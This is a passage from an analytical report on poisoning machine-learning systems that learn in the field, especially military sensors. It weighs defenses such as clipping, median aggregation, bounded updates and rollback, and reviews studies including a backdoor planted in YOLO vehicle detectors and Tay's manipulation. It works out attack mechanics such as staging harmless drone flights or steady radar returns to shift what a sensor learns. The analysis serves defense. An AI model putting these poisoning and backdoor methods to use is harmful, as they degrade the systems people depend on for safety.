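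Bose and colleagues also use certificates to choose a system's learning rate and regularization, looking for values that minimize a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the certified worst case. Because a defender rarely knows the field data in advance, they tune these settings on related tasks, such as telling 4s from 9s, then apply them to a new one, telling 1s from 7s. In tests with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the damage from three attack methods never exceeded the certified limit. The true worst case lies between the damage from the strongest attack they tried and that limit.

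The team has calculated certificates only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, and leaves neural networks to later work. The certificates also assume that the distribution of clean data does not change. They limit the average loss over a very long run, so a system could stay within its certificate for a year and still fail during an attack.

### Detecting damage that accumulates

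Accumulative poisoning prepares a model so that one later batch makes its accuracy collapse. It tends to escape filters that check only the data. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) looks for the preparatory examples by comparing the current model with an older saved copy.

The system runs each incoming example through both the current model and an older copy, then measures how much their outputs differ. An attacker designs its examples to affect the current model, so they usually affect the older copy differently. With one type of network, when the copy was 28 passes through the training data behind the current model, the average difference was 0.73 for clean pictures and 4.02 for poisoned ones. When the copy was only four passes behind, the averages were 0.43 and 0.73. With another type of network, the poisoned pictures did not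 stand out clearly until the copy was 28 passes behind, so a copy from shortly before the attack may be useless.

The system keeps a suspicious picture but alters it slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error, to undo what the attacker did. The table compares this with two other defenses on small color pictures. One, clipping, shortens any update that exceeds a set length. The other, in the third row, applies the same kind of correction as the first defense to every picture, suspicious or not. Accuracy was 86.3% at the start.

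| Defense | After clean data only | After the preparation | After the final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Correcting every picture | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Correcting suspicious pictures | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The new method did best under attack, but clipping came within about two points of it and doesn't need an old copy or a detector. Clipping may therefore be the better choice for a small onboard computer.

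Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the comparison and tried to keep the difference between the two models small, which limited the damage they could do. Under the strictest setting, the final batch lowered an undefended model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 30.0 for an attacker who ignored the comparison.

The defender needs clean data to decide how large a difference is suspicious, and has to raise that threshold as the model learns because clean pictures produce larger differences over time. Clean pictures can also increase the difference when they show something unfamiliar. The team argues that engineers can recognize such pictures more easily than subtle poison. That may be true of street signs among photographs of animals, but a sensor that enters unfamiliar weather needs to learn from the data that looks unfamiliar.

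### Combining updates from many units

A server can combine the reports it receives by taking their median, the middle value in sorted order, instead of their average. The size of an extreme report then no longer matters. The captured sensor that dragged the earlier fleet's average to −1 would leave the median at the honest sensors' +0.1. A related method, the trimmed mean, drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest.

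The median also works without a central server. In the row of three sensors, the middle one received the values −1, 1 and 1. Averaging them lowered its value to 0.33, but their median is 1, so the false lesson spreads no further.

These methods protect the fleet only while most reports are honest and undeceived. Suppose again that the enemy flies six unarmed drones past some of the 50 sensors and lowers the weight in each of those from 2 to −0.14:

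| Deceived sensors | Shared weight after averaging | Shared weight after taking the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 0.71 | −0.14 |

When the enemy deceives 30 sensors, the shared classifier reverses after one round with the median and after two with averaging. Robust methods such as the median follow the majority, and in this case most of the sensors have observed behavior the enemy staged.

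The median also rejects updates that are accurate but rare. If only one drone in the fleet meets a new jammer, its update is an outlier and the other 49 drones learn nothing from it, which defeats a main purpose of sharing. A server could instead hold unusual updates for a person to review, which preserves the information but takes time.

### Testing a change before it takes effect

A gate can also check the updated model instead of the incoming data. The system trains a copy of the model, runs it on stored examples with trusted labels, and deploys it only if it does well enough. This works against any attack that causes errors on those examples.

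The number of examples in a test limits how small a drop in accuracy it can detect. For a classifier that is 90% accurate, a test on 400 examples has a random error of about 1.5 percentage points, so it can easily miss a one-point drop. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.3 points. The gate should compare every candidate with the last version that a person approved, because if each version may be one point worse than the one before, ten updates can lose ten points.

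A model with a backdoor passes any test that doesn't contain the trigger, and a model that an adversary has set up to collapse suddenly when it learns more can pass too. To catch the second kind, the gate could train the copy on a trusted batch before testing it. In the earlier two-stage example, this rehearsal would expose the version with $a = 20$ before a real lesson made its score jump.

*Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), argues that every software update, retraining run or sensor replacement needs fresh evidence that the system is still safe. It proposes keeping up through incremental certification, which rechecks only the safety arguments that a change affects. It also calls for automated searches in simulation to find failures before a new version reaches the field, followed by trials with progressively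 more realistic hardware.

Their institute develops such tools and hopes to supply them, but it acknowledges their gaps. Its search tool has found faults in automatic emergency braking but has not yet been tested against jamming or spoofed sensors. Work on chips that keep learning after deployment has also covered only benign conditions.

During a mission, a system could run a stored test set but could hardly carry out a series of hardware trials. The stored examples also become outdated. If the weather has changed since they were collected, the gate may reject an update that helps in the new conditions.

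### Limiting the total change

Clipping limits each update, but an enemy with enough time can send many. A stricter rule limits the distance between the current model and the last approved one. For a linear classifier with approved weights $w_0$ and a maximum distance $B$, the score of an object $x$ can change by at most

$$|w\cdot x - w_0\cdot x| \le B\,\lVert x\rVert$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the overall size of the measurements. If the approved weight is 2 and $B$ is 1.5, the weight can't fall below 0.5. The classifier will go on labeling the drone at $x = 1$ hostile, with a probability of at least 62%, no matter how many harmless flights it sees. No clean data has to arrive for this to hold.

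Ordinary regularization gives a weaker form of the same protection. In the classifiers that Bose and colleagues studied, it keeps the total size of the weights below a fixed value. But it pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward an approved model, and may still allow a complete reversal.

The limit applies equally to true and false lessons. If the enemy changes its drones so much that the correct weight becomes −1, the system can't learn this until someone approves a new version. The guarantee also offers little protection for objects near the boundary, whose labels a small change can reverse. Limiting parameter changes is less effective for neural networks, because a small change in the parameters can have a large effect on the output. In the version with $a = 20$, the parameters moved by only about 1 when the score rose by 20.

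### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback replaces the current model with a saved copy, which removes everything the system has learned since that copy was made, both true and false. It can undo any kind of poisoning, including a backdoor, if the copy is older than the attack and the learning system can't overwrite the copy.

Keeping suitable copies is easy, since nine of them, saved roughly 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 hours ago, reach back more than ten days. Choosing among them is harder, because a slow attack has no obvious starting point. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues could help a crew find that point, though they designed it to judge incoming examples.

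A system that also keeps a log of its raw observations can restore an old copy, remove the suspicious entries from the log and learn from the rest again. This recovers most of what it learned from genuine data, but requires storage, computing time and a way to recognize the false entries. In a fleet, all units have to be restored together. If only the far sensor in the row of three returned to its old value, its neighbor would start lowering that value again in the next round.

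The system also needs a safe fallback in the meantime. Sofia and colleagues call for cautious default behavior that engineers specify in advance. It should take over when the system loses confidence in its outputs or loses contact, and return control to the operator as soon as possible.

### A system that remembers only its successes

*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Skylark Labs, with coauthors from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, September 2026) describes a design that combines several of these defenses. The system learns only by adding memory capsules to a frozen core, so a new lesson doesn't change any existing capsule or network weight.

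The machine can write a new capsule only when its confidence has dropped and the situation lies near the edge of what an existing capsule covers. It adapts the stored skill to the new situation and tries it, and onboard sensors check whether the action succeeded, for example by measuring contact, grip force or stability. If every phase of the action passes, the machine stores the adapted skill as a new capsule without human approval.

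After the machines had worked through a series of varied situations, the average success rate of individual skills rose from 74.0% to 87.9%, and accuracy on ten longer missions rose from 70.3% to 80.5%. Success on complete tasks rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points on each of the five physical platforms. According to the paper, these measures are not comparable, but the small gain on complete tasks is a reason not to assume that users would notice a 14-point improvement.

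An enemy would find it hard to fake the sensor readings, such as the grip force that shows whether a robot is holding something, but it can arrange for the action to succeed. One of the paper's examples is a ground vehicle that learned its route on open grass and then has to pass through a narrow opening in dense weeds. If it gets through without trouble, it stores the experience. An enemy that controls the area could leave such openings clear until the vehicle uses them routinely, then block or ambush one. The earlier sensor readings would all have been accurate, because the sensors check whether the vehicle followed its path, and the path was clear.

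The covered range could grow quickly because each new capsule becomes a starting point for the next. Suppose each capsule covers the same distance around itself and the enemy always stages a success close to the edge. Two or three successes could then bring in a situation that was originally three radii away. A running average with a window of 1,000 needed 2,000 false observations for a similar shift. However, the old capsules stay unchanged, so staged successes add behavior in new situations without changing what the machine does in familiar ones. Each step must also be physically achievable with an existing skill.

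The paper reports no test of this. Its experiments vary viewpoint, lighting, obstructions and the position and orientation of objects, but none includes an opponent. The paper acknowledges that the machine can reuse a wrong capsule and that nobody has yet measured how often it stores something it shouldn't. A capsule created in the field inherits its success check from the capsule it came from, so any danger the original check misses will go undetected in the new capsule too.

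Separate capsules make rollback easier because an engineer can inspect them and delete the bad ones without retraining. To remove a staged lesson completely, though, the engineer would also have to find the later capsules that grew out of it. The system merges similar capsules to save space, which could combine staged experiences with genuine ones. It also drops capsules it rarely uses and strengthens those that keep succeeding, so an enemy that keeps the opening clear helps preserve the lesson.

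The table sets out what each defense can limit and what the defender has to be able to trust for it to work.

| Defense | Attacks it limits | Trusted resource it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit on inputs | Single extreme examples; it only slows a series of moderate ones | A limit that the enemy can't change |
| Trusted labeling | False labels, but not objects whose true label misleads | A reliable labeler with time to work |
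| Slab filter | Reversal of a linear classifier | Clean examples of each class that are still up to date |
| Certified settings | Adaptive poisoning of averages and linear classifiers, over the long run | A known limit on the attacker's share, and realistic clean data for tuning |
| Clipping | Sudden large changes from one batch | A maximum step that the enemy can't change |
| Comparison with an older copy | Accumulative poisoning | An old enough copy, and clean data to set the threshold |
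| Median or trimmed mean | Forged updates from a minority of units | A majority of units that the enemy has neither captured nor deceived |
| Trusted test before each update | Changes that cause errors on the test examples | A large, current test set that the enemy can't alter |
| Limit on total change | Slow drift, even when the enemy supplies all the data | An approved model that still suits the conditions |
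| Rollback | Any poisoning that began after the copy | A protected copy from before the attack, and a way to date the attack |
| Storing only verified successes | Failed actions and damage to existing skills, but not staged successes | A success check that covers what the enemy might do later |

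## What a real enemy can know, control and check

Attackers in most laboratory studies know how the system learns and when it updates, can supply observations it accepts, and can measure the result. An enemy at war would have to get this knowledge and access by capture, spying, probing or guesswork, and a defender can make all of it harder to get.

### Knowing how the system learns

The value of inside knowledge is easiest to see in evasion. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study for the US research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how well an attacker could fool a fixed image classifier given different amounts of information about it. The classifier sorted small color pictures into ten classes and was right 73% of the time without an attack. An attacker without the model trained a substitute and crafted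 pictures that fooled the substitute.

| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker who had to guess everything did nearly as well as one with an exact copy. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. The team warns that results may differ for other models, and suspects that the pictures were so alike that any substitute would have resembled the original.

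Hiding the model also reduced accuracy. The team considered training three models, each on a third of the data, so that the defender could swap in a new one if a spy stole the first. Each was right only 10% to 12% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

An enemy trying to poison a system that learns during missions needs to know its learning rule more than its current parameters. The enemy could get both from a captured sensor, but the parameters would soon be out of date and would differ from those of sensors elsewhere. The rule stays useful until the defender changes the software, and a spy at the manufacturer could also supply it. Defenders can encrypt the memory or give each unit slightly different settings, so that one captured sensor reveals less about the rest.

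An enemy that guesses the rule wrong may only need more false returns, or it may set off the alarm, depending on the direction of the error. When the air-defense sensor with the fixed margin of 10 has a window of 1,000 returns and receives no clean data, an enemy that knows the window needs 2,000 false returns to hide its strike aircraft. If it thinks the window is 2,000, it strengthens its returns too slowly and needs about 3,050. If it thinks the window is 500, its second return already sets off the alarm. A cautious enemy would therefore assume that the system learns slowly and accept a longer campaign.

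### Getting observations accepted

In the calculations so far, the enemy could place each false return exactly at the edge of what the sensor accepts. Real echoes vary from one scan to the next as an aircraft turns. Suppose the strength of the enemy's returns varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the enemy wants no more than one in a thousand to cause an alarm. It then has to aim 3.1 below the threshold, so the attack needs about 2,900 returns instead of 2,000 and causes about three alarms.

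With a standard deviation of 3, the enemy has to aim so low that it needs about 28,600 returns. At one return every ten seconds, that takes more than three days of continuous hovering. If even a quarter of the returns in the cell were clean, the stored level would stop rising at about 12, far short of the 30 the enemy needs. A transmitter that imitates an echo could hold the signal's strength steadier than an aircraft can, so an enemy with good electronic warfare equipment has an advantage.

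Patterns that defeat a detection model in digital images can fail outdoors, as a RAND field test showed. The team had full knowledge of three models and designed colorful patterns to stop them from detecting a vehicle. When added digitally to images, the patterns cut detection to nearly zero. The team then printed the patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. Above about 100 feet, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a pattern at least the size of a football field.

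One of the team's arguments is weaker. They calculate that even if a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They state that this assumes errors in successive frames are independent, but frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next.

The patterns in the RAND test relied on fine detail, so they had to survive a change of scale. An enemy that flies drones slowly and harmlessly to teach a system a false lesson relies instead on their speed and behavior, which any sensor that tracks them will record. The test is therefore strong evidence that pixel-level attacks fail when copied onto real vehicles, but much weaker evidence that staged behavior would fail.

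### Knowing when the system updates

When a system learns during a mission, the enemy doesn't need to know when updates happen, because every accepted observation takes effect at once, but it does need to know about interruptions. Suppose the crew restores the approved stored levels halfway through the attack, when the enemy's returns have reached a strength of 30. The threshold drops to 20, and the next return sets off the alarm. Restoring old levels at irregular times would make a slow campaign risky for the enemy.

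Timing an attack is harder when the system is retrained between missions. The enemy has to stage its flights before engineers collect the data, hope that the data passes their checks, and strike while the resulting version is in service. It may learn some of the schedule from open sources. The US Navy's contractor for mine-hunting software, for instance, has publicly described how long its updates take. To learn exact release dates and which data is chosen for training, the enemy would probably need a spy or access to the network.

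### Seeing whether the lesson took

A spammer can open an account with the service it is attacking and see whether its own message reaches the inbox. An enemy can't see the sensor's screen, so it has to send something that resembles the strike aircraft and watch for a reaction, intercept the defender's radio traffic, or rely on a spy.

An enemy can't be sure from test flights how often its drones are detected. If ten flights draw no reaction, the detection rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 flights without a reaction, and even then the defender may have detected them all and chosen not to respond. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, advises operators of civilian services in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) to give as little feedback as possible, delay it, and limit how often anyone can probe. An air-defense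 crew can withhold its response when it knows a drone is unarmed, but it can hardly do so when the drone might be carrying a warhead.

An enemy without reliable feedback can still try to teach the system a false lesson. If the flights serve another purpose, such as exhausting the defender's ammunition, the attempt takes no extra effort and the false lesson is a possible bonus. But the enemy would be reckless to plan an expensive raid around a lesson it couldn't confirm the system had learned.

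### Attacks on civilian systems

Spam filters are the clearest real example of attackers repeatedly trying to mistrain a system that learns from its users. Bursztein reports that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them worked. The repetition suggests the spammers thought it worth the effort, or that whatever they gained didn't last.

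The scale of those attempts contrasts with a laboratory result from ten years earlier, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Gmail's operators had defenses that the laboratory filter lacked. Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group can supply, comparing each new classifier with the last, and requiring it to pass a fixed test set. Limiting each group's share pushes attackers to control many accounts, which they can buy on black markets.

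Somebody also fed altered files to VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies share the results. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, credits McAfee researchers with finding many variants of one ransomware program that all had the same creation time, and with tracing them to "metame", a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants couldn't run. According to an early text of the case, *added VirusTotal case-study*, several security companies still began labeling the files as that ransomware, and the files entered their models' training data.

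The sender needed one real sample, an existing tool and an upload page, so the attack took little money and only moderate skill. Neither account identifies the sender or a motive, or measures how much any company's model changed. The case is good evidence that false examples can get past several professional organizations at once when those organizations share a source, but it is unclear whether the attacker gained anything.

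The Tay chatbot took even less skill to manipulate. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016, where users led it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of the users. They paid nothing, needed no technical training, and saw the result of each attempt immediately in Tay's replies. The effect was so public that Microsoft withdrew Tay within about a day of its launch.

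Tay is weaker evidence for poisoning than its fame suggests. Users produced some of the worst posts by telling it to repeat their words, which affected a single reply without changing what the system had learned. Tay also replied to everyone in public, so users could see the results of their attempts, whereas a military sensor reports to its own crew. The closest military parallel is probably a jammer whose effects the enemy can observe directly, because the enemy can then adjust its deception after each attempt.

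### A test on pictures of military vehicles

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoning on a task closer to war. The team, from the Dutch research organization TNO, found no suitable public dataset, so it collected 1,456 pictures containing 2,438 labeled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. It then retrained two widely used object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on poisoned versions of these pictures.

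The attack was a backdoor, meant to make the detector label any vehicle a "military truck" when a small colorful square appeared in a test picture. To plant it, the team blended the square into a share of the training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". The table gives the attack's highest success rate at each share of poisoned pictures, with the detector's F1 score on clean pictures in the same run. F1 combines missed vehicles and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.

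| Detector | Poisoned share of training pictures | Highest attack success | Score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |

The attack worked poorly as a backdoor. It needed a very large share of the data, and once it worked half the time, the detector had become so inaccurate that any competent test would have revealed a problem. The detector also called vehicles "military truck" in pictures without the square, in many cases as often as in pictures with it. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the false labels, rather than the square, probably caused most of the errors. They doubt that the attack is practical as it stands, but add that subtler methods already used against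 simpler classifiers could be much more dangerous if someone adapted them to object detectors.

Their skepticism applies best to the case they studied, in which someone secretly alters a dataset before an army uses it to train a system. Poisoning 20% of the pictures and their labels without being caught would be extremely difficult. But if a system learns in the field what enemy vehicles look like, the enemy could easily supply more than 20% of the examples. It would still have to get the false labels accepted, and the result on clean pictures suggests that anyone who tested the system would notice if the attack had worked.

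The experiment has other limits. The dataset was small, most pictures were taken from the ground, and the team added the squares digitally. Success rates also varied with no clear relation to the size of the square. The 39.4% in the table came from the smallest square tested, while every other size at that share stayed at 24% or below. The team's detection method, which looks for parts of a picture that a separate network can't reproduce accurately, separated clean from poisoned pictures well overall but barely detected squares that small.

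### When a cruder method works better

An enemy has reason to use poisoning only if it works better than the alternatives, and RAND's results suggest it may not. In one experiment, RAND tried to stop a program from recognizing speakers in Mandarin recordings. The program was right 82% of the time on average. A sophisticated attack that adds carefully calculated noise lowered this to 70%, while ordinary static lowered it to 56% and slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the sophisticated attack, which was built to fool transcription rather than speaker recognition, but the simpler methods required no knowledge of the program.

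Another experiment tested metal corner reflectors, which appear as bright spots on radar images. Simulated reflectors on vehicles cut a model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57% to 32%. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score rose to 56%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defender who discovers such a trick can train the model to overcome it.

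That is an argument for learning, especially fast learning, but the retraining relied on labels identifying the vehicle under each reflector. A system learning by itself in the field would have only a bright spot. If it took the absence of a recognizable vehicle as a sign that nothing was there, it would instead learn to ignore bright spots.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study from three years earlier to argue that attacks from academic papers may fail in practice. It adds that an attacker with network access can often do more with ordinary hacking. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), on testing for the US Air Force, similarly calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against probably most attacks on AI.

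Both points are persuasive for an enemy that must break in to reach the data. Someone who can rewrite a sensor's files has little reason to spend months adjusting the system's training examples, except to avoid discovery. But cyber defense doesn't stop an enemy from flying a drone past the sensor in the open. RAND also studied only ways of hiding objects and left decoys for later work, so it didn't test the methods that would matter most against a system that learns in the field.

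### Poisoning as a weapon

Some military writers now recommend data poisoning as a weapon. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the data rivals use to train their military AI. It would do this in peacetime, under the laws that govern covert action. Conti writes in a personal capacity, and the article is not US policy.

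Conti, who advocates poisoning as a weapon, thinks a compromised engineer inside the rival's program would have the best chance of success, although recruiting one is also the hardest and riskiest option. Failing that, he suggests small distortions that accumulate over time. He expects China and Russia to check their data sources, look for anomalies and monitor how their models behave, and he claims only that poisoning may raise the likelihood of misidentification. He looks first to spies and laboratories and treats camouflage and decoys as a supplement.

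The damage might also spread beyond the intended target. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* warns that armed forces and civilians share and reuse datasets, so data poisoned to corrupt a targeting system could end up in a humanitarian one. Poisoning through staged flights is less likely to spread this way, because few civilian systems learn from air-defense radar.

In April 2024, Jennifer Swanson, then in charge of software acquisition for the US Army, asked how anyone could manage a system that keeps learning on the battlefield and make sure it doesn't "completely go wild". The Army had asked perhaps a hundred companies how to keep a machine-learning pipeline secure and got few answers, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. The description of SABER, a US program that aims to secure battlefield AI, refers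 to the "theoretical risks" of data poisoning. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted it as *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025).

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, argues that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and that governments should plan to operate with partly corrupted data. Israel's cyber directorate and the defense ministry's research arm supported the study. The four cases in its summary are all civilian: the chatbot Tay, manipulation of Wikipedia and a large image collection, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin. These cases support the claim that attackers can corrupt public data but provide little evidence about sensors that learn from what flies past them.

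The number of possible targets is growing. Bresnick and Probasco list the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the states adopting AI to support military decisions, and report that US forces used the Maven Smart System for targeting in the Iran conflict. These systems don't necessarily learn during a mission, so the list shows how much armed forces depend on data, not how many systems an enemy could teach in the field.

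### Whether it has already happened

The evidence above includes no confirmed case of an enemy corrupting what a fielded military system learns. Swanson said in 2024, "I don't think our data is poisoned now." An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) said it was unclear whether the Pentagon had already encountered the problem in its own systems.

The absence of a confirmed public case would be informative only if a successful attack were likely to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that such an attack has succeeded somewhere. Hearing of no cases should lower that estimate to about 2% if nine out of ten successes would become public, but only to about 18% if one out of ten would.

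The second figure is probably closer to reality. When a sensor misses an aircraft because it has learned a false lesson, the failure looks the same as one caused by a bad setting or an inattentive crew, and investigators after a raid will usually accept one of those simpler explanations. A defender that did find the cause would have good reason to keep it secret, and so would an attacker that hoped to use the method again.

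Secrecy isn't evidence of hidden successes, though. Armed forces rarely disclose which of their systems learn during missions, and if very few systems do, enemies have had few chances to manipulate them. If a particular sensor came under suspicion, investigators with its log and an earlier copy of the model could repeat the learning with and without the suspicious flights to see whether the sensor would have detected the aircraft it missed.

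## The argument against in-mission learning, premise by premise

Armed forces have to decide whether a system may learn during a mission without a confirmed case of an enemy exploiting it. The argument for forbidding it has five premises:

1. The enemy shapes much of what a system observes about it.
2. In-mission learning acts on those observations before a person has reviewed them.
3. A feasible amount of crafted data can produce a change the enemy can use.
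4. Nobody can reliably catch or limit that change during the mission.
5. The expected harm, including the loss of validity of earlier tests, exceeds the gain from adapting at once.

Therefore, armed forces should bar such learning or limit it tightly.

The argument supports a complete ban on in-mission learning only if limits don't work. If they do, it supports letting systems learn within limits, so the fourth premise matters more than the others.

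### How much of the data the enemy shapes

The first premise is true almost by definition for a system that learns to recognize enemy equipment, because the enemy decides what to build and launch.

An enemy shapes data simply by fighting. If it switches to a faster engine because the old one is out of stock, the sensor's data changes, and the defender badly wants to learn from that change. Enemy behavior is a threat only if it differs from what the enemy will do later, and staging such behavior uses up fuel, airframes and time. The decoys in Russian drone swarms suggest that a large army can stage a lot of it.

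The enemy's share also depends on what the system is learning. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* argues for learning after deployment partly with examples without an enemy: the ocean below 6,000 meters, the surface of Mars and the inside of a radioactive reactor. A military robot learning how its gripper behaves on wet metal is in much the same position, as is a sonar adjusting to a muddy seabed. The premise is false or nearly false for these tasks.

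The enemy can supply a small share of the data overall but a large share in one place, as when a drone hovers in a single radar cell. Designers should therefore calculate the enemy's share for the smallest part of the model that learns separately, such as one radar cell, one class of object or one subject in an assistant's memory. By that measure, the premise holds for data on enemy equipment, feedback from the enemy's reactions and background levels stored cell by cell. It does not hold for most of what a machine learns about itself or for averages over a wide area.

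### Whether anyone reviews the change

In-mission learning happens before review by definition, so the only way to deny the second premise is to change the design. A sensor with 1,000 cells and one return per cell every ten seconds makes 8.64 million updates a day. Nobody can check each one, but the sensor could hold its updates for an hour and show the crew a map of the proposed changes. If a crew member has to accept the changes before they take effect, the system no longer learns in-mission in the sense used here.

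How much that helps depends on what the crew member knows. Suppose the enemy raises the level in one cell from 10 to 13.6 over the hour. On the map this looks like a rain shower, and a crew member who sees only the same radar picture can't tell the difference any better than the sensor could. A weather report or a second radar would help here, but neither would have helped with the unarmed Gerberas, because their "harmless" labels were all correct.

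A person can also review the range of possible changes in advance. Radio receivers already adjust their own amplification constantly, within a range that an engineer chose and tested. If engineers allow the stored level to move no more than 6 from its approved value, and test the sensor at both ends of that range, then someone has reviewed every level it can reach, although nobody has confirmed that the present level suits the current weather. The premise is still true of each update, but it supports the argument much less when the range is narrow.

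### Whether a real enemy could do it

In theory, the attacks take little effort. Six harmless flights can reverse a simple classifier, and five and a half hours of hovering can blind one cell of a radar with a short memory. In practice, the enemy doesn't know the learning rule, can't see the sensor's screen and can't hold an echo steady, so the attack takes days instead of hours. These obstacles are serious for an enemy planning one decisive raid that depends on the system having learned a lesson the enemy can't confirm.

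They matter less to an enemy that attacks every night. Suppose it sends ten drones each night and the sensor normally detects nine. If harmless flights on other routes lower that to seven, three drones get through instead of one, whether or not the enemy knows why. The enemy can benefit from a false lesson without planning it, as Russia might have with its unarmed Gerberas.

Dropping the requirement of intent makes the premise easier to satisfy but somewhat weakens the argument. When a sensor's assessment is wrong because an enemy changed tactics without trying to deceive it, the error reflects a general problem with learning from the past, which also affects people and frozen models.

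The evidence supports the premise for simple learners when the enemy supplies most of the data that one part of the model learns from. For neural networks watching real aircraft, the premise is still a reasonable inference from digital experiments. There has been no demonstration in the field, and anyone who waits for one before accepting the premise accepts the risk in the meantime.

### Catching a change and limiting it

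There is strong evidence that a crew can't reliably detect a harmful change. An adversary's steady push in one direction looks statistically the same as a real change in the world. Accuracy on recent data can stay normal until the harm has occurred, and a system can learn something false even from correctly labeled data. Outside information sometimes resolves the question, as it did for Squadron Leader Igoe, but a system alone on a mission may have none.

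If the model is a stored average or a linear classifier, the designer can still limit the change by keeping the model within a fixed distance of the approved version. No amount of enemy data can then push it further, so the fourth premise, as stated, is false for these models.

A defender of the premise can reply that modern systems use neural networks, in which a small change to the parameters can have a large effect on the output. That is true, but a designer can limit the output instead. Let a frozen network give each object $x$ a score $s_0(x)$, where a positive score means hostile, and let the system learn only a correction $c(x)$ that it adds to the score:

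$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \max\big(-C,\ \min(C,\ c(x))\big)$$

No score can move by more than $C$, whatever the correction has learned, even if it has learned a backdoor. With $C = 1$, an object that the approved network scores at 3 is still classified as hostile, while one at 0.5 can flip to harmless. The guarantee holds for a network of any size, because it doesn't depend on how the correction works. The limit also prevents the system from learning in the field to recognize a new weapon that the frozen network scores at −3.

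The CFAM paper offers proofs, under stated assumptions, that when its design adds new memories to a frozen core, those memories act only locally and with limited authority. Such proofs can show that a bad lesson applies only in a limited area, but they can't show that a lesson is good, and the enemy may only need a bad one to apply in one place.

A narrower version of the premise is still hard to deny: nobody can reliably catch a harmful change during a mission, and a limit strict enough to prevent serious harm also keeps the system from learning some of what it was supposed to learn.

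### Harm against gain

The fifth premise is a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the enemy exploits a learned change during a mission, $H$ the harm if it does, $V$ the cost of no longer being able to rely on earlier tests, and $G$ the gain from adapting at once instead of waiting for the next approved version. The premise holds if

$$pH + V > G$$

The faster an army retrains its systems, the weaker its case for letting them learn during a mission, because the gain from that learning counts only until the next version arrives. If a frozen system's daily loss from a change in conditions is $g$ and the next version takes $d$ days, then the gain $G$ is at most $g \times d$. The US Navy's contractor says it cut the time needed to update underwater drones from as much as six months to days. If that means from 180 days to five, the maximum gain falls by a factor of 36.

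Much of the evidence that armies must adapt quickly supports quick retraining rather than in-mission learning. Sofia and colleagues point out that armies buy hardware on a cycle of decades, while the software and AI models on it have to change within days or hours. They cite Ukraine, where being able to revise software quickly has influenced results over months instead of years. An army can keep up on either timescale by releasing reviewed updates, provided its reviewers are fast and its communications links work.

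The CFAM paper has a better argument for learning in the field, because it concerns robots that no release can reach. A robot in a mine shaft may be out of contact for the whole mission, in which case $d$ is the length of the mission and retraining can't help until it ends. The paper also reports that, in simulation, its method's performance on earlier tasks fell by only 0.5 percentage points as it learned new ones, compared with 11.4 for a common method that trains a small add-on to a network. These figures measure only accidental forgetting, because nobody was trying to mislead the robots.

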